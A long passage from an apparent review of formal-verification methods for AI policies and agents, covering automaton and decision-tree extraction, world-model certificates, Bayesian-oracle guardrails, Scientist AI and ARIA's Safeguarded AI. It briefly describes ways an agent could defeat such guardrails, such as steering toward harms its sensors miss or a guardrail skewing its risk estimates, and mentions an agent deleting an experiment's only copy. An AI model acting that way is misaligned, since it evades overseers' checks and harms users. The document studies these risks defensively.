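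The approach is attractive because neural networks are hard to verify directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to deployment. A tree, an automaton or a short program divides the possible situations into a limited number of cases, and an algorithm can work out what the policy will do in each one.

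### Learning an automaton from queries

The oldest of these methods comes from formal language theory. An automaton reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, changes state as it reads, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the state it ends in. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query tests a guess at the whole automaton, and the answer either confirms the guess or gives a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the guess is wrong.

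Suppose a robot moves around a ring of three rooms, starting at the charger. The letter *c* stands for a move one room clockwise, and *a* for a move one room anticlockwise. The automaton accepts a sequence of moves if the sequence brings the robot back to the charger. L* is given the two letters but not the number of rooms.

L* starts with the shortest sequences. The automaton accepts the empty sequence and rejects *c* and *a*, so there must be at least two states, "home" and "away". Two more membership queries test the moves from "away", and the automaton rejects *cc* and accepts *ca*. The first guess is therefore that either move leads from home to away, and that from away, *c* changes nothing and *a* leads home. This guess accepts *aa*, but in a ring of three rooms, two anticlockwise moves leave the robot one room from the charger, so *aa* comes back as a counterexample.

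The mistake was to treat the robot's position after *c* and its position after *a* as the same state. One more anticlockwise move brings the robot home from the first but not from the second. L* adds this test to its table as a new column:

| Moves so far | Accepted? | Accepted after one more *a*? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | 1 |
| *c* | no | yes | 2 |
| *a* | no | no | 3 |
| *cc* | no | no | 3 |
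| *ca* | yes | no | 1 |
| *ac* | yes | no | 1 |
| *aa* | no | yes | 2 |

The table now has three different patterns of answers, so there are three states. The last four rows show where each move leads from states 2 and 3. The second guess is correct. L* needed eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a vector of numbers as memory. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the sequence, but equivalence queries are difficult because nobody has the network's true automaton to compare with the guess.

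They solve this by building a second, cruder automaton from the same network. Their program divides the space of memory vectors into regions and treats each region as a state, starting with a single region. It then looks for a sequence on which this automaton and L*'s guess disagree, and runs the network to find out which is wrong. If L*'s guess is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the program splits a region and resumes the search. PCML also looks for disagreements between two models and settles them by running the agent. As Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between their two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

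The method worked well on networks that had learned something simple. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. The ring of rooms is equivalent to the sixth of these grammars. Nine experiments used networks trained on more complex languages, each defined by a random ten-state automaton. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. They agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences on average, even at a length of 1,000 symbols.

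It also exposed networks that had learned the wrong thing. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, had correctly classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples, but the search found in under five seconds that it accepted "25.net". The program checks every counterexample on the network, so this is a real fault in the network even though the extracted automaton was useless. After three minutes, the automaton had 134 states and its accuracy was little better than chance.

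L* has two drawbacks for assessing modern agents. The equivalence check in this version needs the network's memory vectors, which a black-box agent doesn't reveal, and L* also takes many queries. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) describes querying an agent thousands of times while it operates live software as impractical. Its method uses two to ten recorded runs to identify the states that every successful run has to pass through.

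### VIPER and decision trees

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. One way to copy a network is to record its choices and fit a tree to them, but the tree will make small mistakes that lead it into states the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the tree act, recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and training a new tree on all the data collected so far.

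DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the network afterwards, and let V(*s*) be the reward from following the network throughout. The weight of a state is

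```
weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)     (minimum over all actions a)
```

Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples its data, drawing each example with probability proportional to its weight. If a cleaning robot at the top of a staircase can expect a reward of 100 from the network's choice and 0 from driving forward, that state has a weight of 100. In an empty hall where even the worst action leads to a reward of 98, the weight is 2. VIPER draws the staircase fifty times as often, so the tree's limited number of tests go toward getting the staircase right.

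A theorem supports this weighting. Over *T* steps, a policy trained this way does worse than the network by at most about *T* times its weighted training error, plus a small term. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains an extra factor that can grow with *T* in tasks where one wrong move forfeits all later reward. However, the theorem requires a convex training loss, and the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover VIPER's trees. Any guarantee about them has to come from verifying the finished tree.

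Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a cart that balances a pole, and a simulated running robot called half-cheetah:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Network's score | Tree's score | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | how far five sampled states can change before its action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after a repair |
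| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 | nothing |

DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

The strongest result is for simplified Pong. The researchers set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, which would mean the game goes on forever. The ball's motion and the tree's choices can both be written as linear inequalities, so Z3, an automatic solver, could search for a starting position that breaks this rule. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The researchers added a test to the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, ran Z3 again, and obtained a proof that the tree never loses. Each run took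 about five seconds.

The other proofs cover less. The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers only ten steps, while a perfect run lasts 200. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of the game, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. They could only calculate how much the readings at a given state can change before the tree picks a different action. This took under three seconds per state. For a neural policy, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

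A faithful copy also has the original's faults. When the researchers tried to prove that the cart settles into a stable balance, they found that neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They had to train a new tree to imitate a classical controller with a stability guarantee instead.

A tree that a solver can verify may still be too big for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reader can always trace which tests led a VIPER tree to a given action, but can't work through a deep tree unaided. Some of that size is unnecessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

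### Policies with memory, and programs

VIPER's trees choose actions using only the current state. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) worked with recurrent policies that play Atari games from screen images and can retain information from earlier frames. They converted each policy into a Moore machine, an automaton with an action attached to every state.

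Their method passes the network's memory and its summary of the screen through separate narrow layers whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1. They insert these layers into the trained network and, if the score drops, retrain it to reproduce its original choices. They then play many games, list every combination of values that occurs, and merge the states that behave identically. For Boxing, merging reduced more than a thousand states to 13. The table shows the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest one where several tied.

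| Game | States | Distinct observations | Network's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 24 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 13 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 27 | 1,820 | 1,430 |
| Breakout | 8 | 30 | 773 | 423 |

The Bowling machine has only one observation, so the policy ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves, which isn't obvious from watching it play.

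The loss in Breakout is more worrying for a safety assessor, because it shows that a machine can match the network almost all the time and still get a decisive moment wrong. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The machine doesn't press it, and the game times out. Koul and colleagues explain that the narrow layers reproduce the network poorly in rare situations because training included few examples of them.

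These machines are also less transparent than their size suggests. A neural network still converts each screen into one of the 10 or 30 observations, and the researchers had not yet worked out what the observations mean. They left proving formal properties to future work.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned networks into Python programs. Their system, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights, groups the memory vectors into clusters, and tries to read the clusters as whole numbers or bits. The network then amounts to a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

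MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks on lists of numbers, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. One of the programs it produced uses the schoolbook method of adding binary numbers digit by digit with a carry. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no test of the network could have established.

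Before counting successes, Michaud and colleagues excluded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, and no network needed more than 81 numbers of memory. MIPS often failed when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, because there were no clean clusters to find.

Other researchers write the policy as a program without analyzing a network's internals. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a 2018 method that searches possible programs and uses a neural policy only as a guide. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) applies programmatic policies to factory scheduling and argues that they are usually easier to verify than networks. It illustrates this with a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions, which makes the policy easier to inspect but doesn't prove any of its properties.

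### Replacing the network

A proof about an extracted tree covers the deployed system if engineers replace the network with the tree, but not if they only use the tree to describe the network. The missed ball in simplified Pong was a fault in the tree that the original network didn't have, so an assessor who used the tree as a description would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network. The proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't extend to the network either, and Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

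Recent work on replacement often trains a tree from the start instead of extracting one, and a later section discusses the wider merits of this approach. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a tree and tries to verify it. The tree's tests divide the state space into rectangular boxes, and the tree always takes the same action within each box. Starting from all permitted initial states, the verifier calculates which boxes the system can reach after one step, splits them along the tree's tests, and repeats. It rounds the boxes outwards, so they contain every state the system can reach and some that it can't. In the terms used earlier, the calculation is complete but not sound. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

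If the verifier finds a tree unsafe, VESPA traces the bad states back several steps and starts half of the next training episodes from there. On a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, this turned an unverified tree into a verified one in 53 of 60 runs. Each of the 53 proofs shows that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position in the task. On cart-pole, the average number of steps the verifier could guarantee rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, against a target of 200. Earlier work on tree policies had verified ten steps.

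König and colleagues also found that a high score is a poor guide to whether a tree can be proved safe. None of the cart-pole trees with near-perfect average scores passed verification for the full 200 steps, and the verifier could prove one of them safe for only 27. The verifier can wrongly label a safe tree unsafe, so these results don't prove that all of the trees would drop the pole.

Both tasks are tiny by current standards, with two or four numbers to describe the state. For harder tasks, one option is to replace only the top layer of the policy. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) does this with NEXUS, in which a few readable rules choose among neural skills. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, the rules send the submarine to the surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. Otherwise it fights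 any nearby enemy, and if there is none, it goes after the next diver. NEXUS needs four such rules and checks about three conditions per decision, compared with 16 rules and about 24 conditions for NUDGE, an earlier system with rules for every individual movement.

In most comparisons NEXUS scored as well as ordinary neural policies or better, so readable rules at this level need not reduce performance. A language model drafts the rules from the game's manual and a person has to check and correct them, so they are not extracted from a network. A reader of the rules can confirm that the submarine will head for the surface whenever the oxygen reading is low, but reaching it in time depends on the neural skill, which is as opaque as before.

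### Describing the network

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use decision trees to make claims about neural networks that remain in use. The networks control teams of five to seven simulated drones that send each other messages. The researchers fitted a tree to each drone's network and translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Of the 18 properties they checked, 16 held. For example, the computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the permitted 1%.

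The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, so a tree and its network would differ about four times per drone in a run of 200 steps. The researchers therefore also simulated the original networks, and the results stayed within 0.6 percentage points of PRISM's figures. This is good evidence that the trees describe the networks well, but an assessor who trusts those simulations could estimate the networks' collision rate directly from them, without the proof. The proof would be stronger evidence if the trees flew the drones, though it would still depend on an estimated model of how neighbouring drones behave. The trees are also hard to read, with about 1,800 decision points each at a depth of 15.

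High agreement can hide serious errors in a description. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, fitted trees to two driving policies in a traffic simulator, using only records of what the cars did. Even heavily simplified trees predicted more than 90% of the actions. When the researchers let trees drive, those with suitable features rarely crashed or brought traffic to a halt. A tree with plausible but wrong features, which included nothing about junctions, couldn't drive at all. Trees trained only on the smallest track did badly on the others. Some later methods bound the imitation's error, as the section on vocabulary explains.

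So far, automata can only describe language-model agents. An automaton with 25 states can summarise how an agent repairs software, but it can't write the repair. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues built automata from twelve public datasets of recorded agent runs. They labelled each message with an activity, such as searching, editing or running a command, and created one state per activity plus a starting state. An agent that searches, edits and searches again returns to the "search" state, so repeated work shows up as a loop.

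The automata have between 7 and 43 states and can retrace at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs. They are small because each state records only the latest activity, so their size isn't evidence that the agents are simple. For the same reason, they predict the next step no better than a table of which activity tends to follow which. *ATLAS* uses a less restrictive method, which assigns two situations to different states if the agent later behaves differently, even when its latest action was the same.

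Cho and colleagues used their automata, together with details such as message length and error rate, to predict which runs would fail. On the best dataset, the prediction ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. Such predictions could help an operator decide which runs to inspect, but they don't prove anything about the agent. Other groups quantify the uncertainty in what they learn from recorded runs. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), ProbGuard learns a Markov chain and issues warnings with statistical error bounds. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds tests of whether a Markov chain fits the runs.

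Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the runs of four language models on customer-service tasks, and it could retrace each model's runs perfectly. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the automaton's structure more than the model does. If so, we can't tell from the structure alone which of the four models is safer to deploy. Their method also deletes most transitions that occur only once in the data, to remove one-off digressions. This makes the diagram cleaner, but it may also remove a step that a safety check should catch, such as the deletion of an experiment's only copy, which Rahman and colleagues recorded.

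## Writing an explicit world model and checking actions against it

Language-model agents do too many different things for a small tree or automaton to replace them. Another approach is to leave the agent unchanged and write a model of its surroundings. Whenever the agent proposes a plan, a separate program uses this world model to work out what the plan could lead to, and blocks the plan if the risk is too high. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call this family of methods "guaranteed safe AI". They argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

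### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model here returns a set of probability distributions over next states, rather than a single one, because some uncertainties have no reliable probabilities. An engineer can measure how often a robot's battery fails, but not how likely a visitor is to step into the robot's path. The model can instead list everything the visitor might do, and a plan must then be safe in every case.

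The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, such as the probability that the policy injures someone. It can cover things that a reward usually can't express, like the order of events or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to be fully satisfiable, so that the agent gains nothing by optimizing further.

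The verifier calculates this number or an upper limit on it, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. Because the verifier examines only what the agent proposes to do, the agent can remain a black box. This is the main difference from the extracted trees and programs of the previous section, which require a readable policy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be much easier to obtain than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They regard it as an empirical question which is easier in a given domain.

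Their definition also requires the world model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. In the terms used earlier, the model has to be complete but need not be sound, because raising a false alarm does less damage than wrongly judging an action safe.

### A certificate for one plan

Suppose a fully charged robot plans to vacuum the hall and return to its charger. The specification allows at most a 1% chance that it ends up with a flat battery away from the charger. According to the world model, the battery has between a 0.2% and 0.4% chance of dying during vacuuming, and at most a 0.5% chance of dying on the way back, even if the robot has to go around a visitor. These numbers are invented.

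A certificate for this plan can be a short table that gives an upper limit on the risk in each situation:

| Situation | Claimed limit | Worst case after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Charged, about to vacuum | 0.009 | 0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × 0.005 = 0.00898 |
| Hall clean, on the way back | 0.005 | 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0 = 0.005 |
| At the charger | 0 | the plan is over |
| Battery flat, away from the charger | 1 | the harm has happened |

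The certificate is valid if no number in the last column exceeds the claimed limit beside it. In that case, we can work backwards from the end of the plan to show that each claimed limit is an upper limit on the probability of harm from that point on. The limit at the start of the plan is 0.009, which is below 1%, so the verifier approves the plan. If the plan included vacuuming two such rooms before returning, the worst-case probability of harm would be 1 − 0.996² × 0.995 ≈ 0.013, and the verifier would reject it.

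Finding a suitable table can be very hard for a realistic system, but checking one takes only arithmetic, so it doesn't matter whether the table came from a person or an untrustworthy AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about formal proofs, which a program of a few hundred lines can check.

In case the world model is wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing its predictions with what happens during operation, and handing control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. A backup is needed because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't just be switched off.

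### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if someone managed to build them. The three scales are separate, so a level 3 world model doesn't correspond to a level 3 verifier.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitive verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
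| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some terms | Automated search for failures, from outside |
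| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
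| 9 | | | Proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for instance by modeling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems in well-understood surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models can be accurate enough for anything that deals with people or the economy. One alternative they suggest is to have language models write the world model as a program. They place this approach at level 2, 3 or possibly 4 on their scale, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program.

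### World models written by language models

In 2024 Tang, Key and Ellis introduced WorldCoder, an agent that builds a world model by writing code and interacting with its environment. Such a model can start out very simple. A language model might first write this rule for the cleaning robot:

```
def vacuum(state):
    state.floor = "clean"
    return state
```

The robot then vacuums at 10% charge, and the battery dies with the floor still dirty. The program has predicted a clean floor, so the language model receives the code together with the failed prediction and writes a new version:

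```
def vacuum(state):
    if state.charge < 20:
        state.charge = 0
    else:
        state.floor = "clean"
    return state
```

The new version has to reproduce the earlier observations as well as the latest one. If it doesn't, the language model tries again. Anyone who can read code can see the threshold of 20 and ask where it came from. The language model guessed it, since a threshold of 15 or 40 might fit the observations equally well.

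Other systems start from a written description instead of observations. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a short text about a task into a PDDL model. In one task, Ring and Peg, a robot arm has to sort coloured rings onto pegs of the same colours. The text lists the actions "move", "pick" and "place", the objects, the starting positions and the goal. The language model has to work out the predicates, conditions and effects itself.

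PDDLCoder proceeds as follows:

1. The language model writes one file with the rules of the task and another with the specific problem. A parser checks every later edit and rejects it if it contains a syntax error.
2. The language model can call Fast Downward, a standard planning program, which has one minute to find a plan. If the goal is unreachable, it receives a report that includes the number of reachable facts and the number of actions whose conditions can never hold.
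3. If there is a plan, a second language model translates it into the format of the test environment.
4. A third language model compares the translated plan with the original text. It doesn't see the PDDL files, so it has to judge whether the actions make sense in themselves.
5. The first language model revises the files and chooses what to check next, for up to 50 rounds.

The fourth step catches errors that the planner can't. In Ring and Peg, early versions often allow the arm to take a ring from underneath another one. The planner accepts this because the rules don't forbid it. The third language model flags it as physically impossible, and the repair is to add a condition that no other ring lies on top.

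Laule and colleagues ran the final plans in simulated environments whose rules PDDLCoder had never seen. A plan succeeded only if every action was possible and the last state met the goal. The benchmark had 106 problems from four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps, and PDDLCoder solved 95 of them (89.6%). Language models that wrote plans directly, without a PDDL model, solved at most 74.5%. Earlier methods of generating PDDL, which the researchers adapted to the benchmark, solved at most 45.3%. Three of the domains are well-known planning problems that a language model may have seen in training, but the researchers created the fourth, Ring and Peg.

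This is good evidence that language models can write world models for planning, but weaker evidence that those world models are fit for safety checks, because a successful plan tests only the actions it contains. If a rule for "place" omitted that a ring breaks when dropped from too high, every plan that places rings gently would still succeed. Laule and colleagues don't claim that their PDDL models are equivalent to the hidden ones. Their benchmark is also deterministic and fully observable, unlike most places where a robot could do harm.

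*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding test. Its system repairs its PDDL rules on a single problem per domain, then must solve ten new problems with the same rules. The system solved substantially more problems than earlier methods across ten competition domains. However, the repairs stop as soon as one planner finds a plan for the first problem. Removing conditions makes problems easier to solve, so a model with a missing condition can pass this check. Another language model reviews each action beforehand, but mainly for consistency errors, such as duplicate predicates or parameters in the wrong order.

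A safety assessor can look for the remaining errors by running experiments in the real environment. The world-model probes in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models*, described earlier, run such experiments from saved states. Until the experiments have covered every case, several models will fit the evidence, and the assessor has to decide which to trust.

### Bounding the risk across several world models

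In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way to make this decision. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which, and the committee must judge an action that some members consider safe and others dangerous.

Suppose the cleaning robot wants to vacuum a doorway at 30% charge, and the harm to avoid is that it breaks down there and someone trips over it. Three theories differ on how much charge the job needs. Each theory's posterior probability is proportional to how plausible it was at the outset multiplied by how well it predicted the observations. The numbers are again invented.

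| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming needs 20% charge | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Vacuuming needs 30% charge | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| Vacuuming needs 38% charge | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Adding up the products gives an average risk of about 15%. If the limit is 20%, the robot may go ahead, although the risk is twice the limit if the second theory is right. The committee could instead use the most pessimistic theory, which gives 90%. The true risk is no higher than that as long as one of the three theories is right, but under this rule a single far-fetched theory could block almost any action.

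Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the highest product, which is both cautious and plausible. Here it is the second theory, so the estimated risk is 40% and the robot has to recharge first. To see when this estimate is high enough, let *P*(τ) be the posterior probability of a theory τ and *h*(τ) the probability of harm according to it. Let τ\* be the true theory and τ′ the one with the highest product:

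```
P(τ′) h(τ′) ≥ P(τ*) h(τ*)     because τ′ has the highest product
      h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*)           as soon as P(τ*) ≥ P(τ′)
```

The estimate is therefore at least as high as the true risk once the true theory is the most probable. Bengio and colleagues prove that this will eventually happen if the observations are independent samples from the same source, the list of theories is countable, and the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. They also derive a bound for dependent data, such as consecutive steps of a single run.

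For a real system, "eventually" is a serious limitation, because the theorem doesn't give the number of observations required. In the table, an estimate of 40% would be far too low if the third theory were true. The true theory may also be missing from the list. If so, the probability concentrates on the theories that fit the data best overall, which can still be wrong about a rare kind of harm.

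Bengio and colleagues also describe how an agent could undermine such a check. If the system infers harm from its sensor readings, the agent may steer towards unusual states where harm occurs but the sensors don't detect it.

### Scientist AI

An advanced guardrail of this kind would itself be a powerful AI system, and it might skew its risk estimates to bring about outcomes it prefers. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to work on Scientist AI, a design that avoids this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed argument for the design so far. The design's core is a neural network that only estimates how probable statements are, given its training data. Any planning or acting happens in separate code that people can audit.

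They expect two features of the training to keep the predictor from developing goals. One is the format of the data. If an author writes that red is the best colour, the dataset records that this person made the claim, not that the claim is true. The predictor can then learn what people say without learning to talk as they do. The dataset likewise records an instruction hidden in a document as part of what the document says. It treats only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts.

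The other feature is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. It may learn to predict what will happen if it gives a certain forecast, but its score depends only on a fixed dataset. Developers also cannot choose between two versions based on which had better results after release.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements in ordinary language that could help answer a question, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. These statements are the part of the world model that people can read. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the question of whether the claim is true.

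The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It measures the difference in log-odds:

```
rise = logit Q(harm | release) − logit Q(harm | withhold)
logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )
```

Here *Q* is the predictor's estimate. The system withholds the answer if the rise reaches a chosen threshold. To check an agent's actions the same way, it would compare each one with a cautious default. The scale is sensitive to increases in small risks but fairly insensitive to increases in large ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, a rise of 0.69 on this scale. It would release an answer that raises the probability from 30% to 31%, a rise of only 0.05, even though this adds ten times as much risk in absolute terms.

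The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. It groups all possible predictors into bands of similar training loss, or overall error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training increases this share within a band. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

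The proof takes a few lines. The argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated in practice. To show why *R* might be tiny, they use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

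They are right not to rely on this figure, because errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge thousands of messages in the same way without any coordination. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes due to limited data or computing power from the theorem's scope, but those mistakes would harm a user just as much.

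The theorem also measures danger by what the data imply, so it doesn't protect against a hazard that the data don't reveal. Even a perfectly honest predictor might approve many answers that are individually acceptable but harmful together, and developers would have to rule this out separately. Much of the design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into attributed claims has to achieve, but they have no complete algorithm for it.

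### Whether the world is too complex to model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can write the world models that such guarantees require. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a verifier would also need accurate data about the initial conditions, which are very hard to collect. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss them.

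Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. They doubt that anyone can model people's behaviour both readably and accurately, so they propose listing everything a person might do. This protects against false assurance but can make the verifier useless. If the model in the certificate example allowed a visitor to block the way to the charger indefinitely, the worst case on the way back would be certain failure, and the verifier would reject every plan that ends at the charger. To get any such plan approved, someone has to decide what visitors won't do, and the guarantee then depends on that decision. Small errors in the model also accumulate over long plans, as the section on safety checks explains.

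Another reply is that AI systems can only be a serious danger if they can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because it suggests that a neural network could contain such a model, but not that anyone could write it in a form that a verifier can use. An agent can also succeed by adjusting its plan as it goes, while a certificate has to cover every possible outcome in advance.

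Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people criticize those assumptions. Tests, for example, assume that the system will face similar conditions in use. This is a reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough to justify a low estimate of the probability of harm.

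In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, along with AI systems that are far better at mathematics. Such systems would make proofs easier to produce, but Dickson is mainly concerned about the model that the proofs are about, and better mathematics doesn't supply missing facts about biology.

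The most practical reply is to choose narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials, chips that work only in a permitted place, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser that blocks a fixed list of sequences needs almost no model of biology, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list.

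They also envision a more ambitious version, in which an AI system verifies that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. This would require a model of how molecular structures cause disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the role of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

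Software is the most promising narrow domain because people wrote its rules, so a model of it can be almost exact. But even that model has to leave some things out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The largest programme to come out of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has moved in the same direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 under David Dalrymple, and its budget is now £59 million. According to Innovate UK's 2024 call for applications, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped to reach the level of assurance people expect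 from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to do this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the original plan had relied on the possibility that companies would not release high-risk models openly, which turned out to be wrong.

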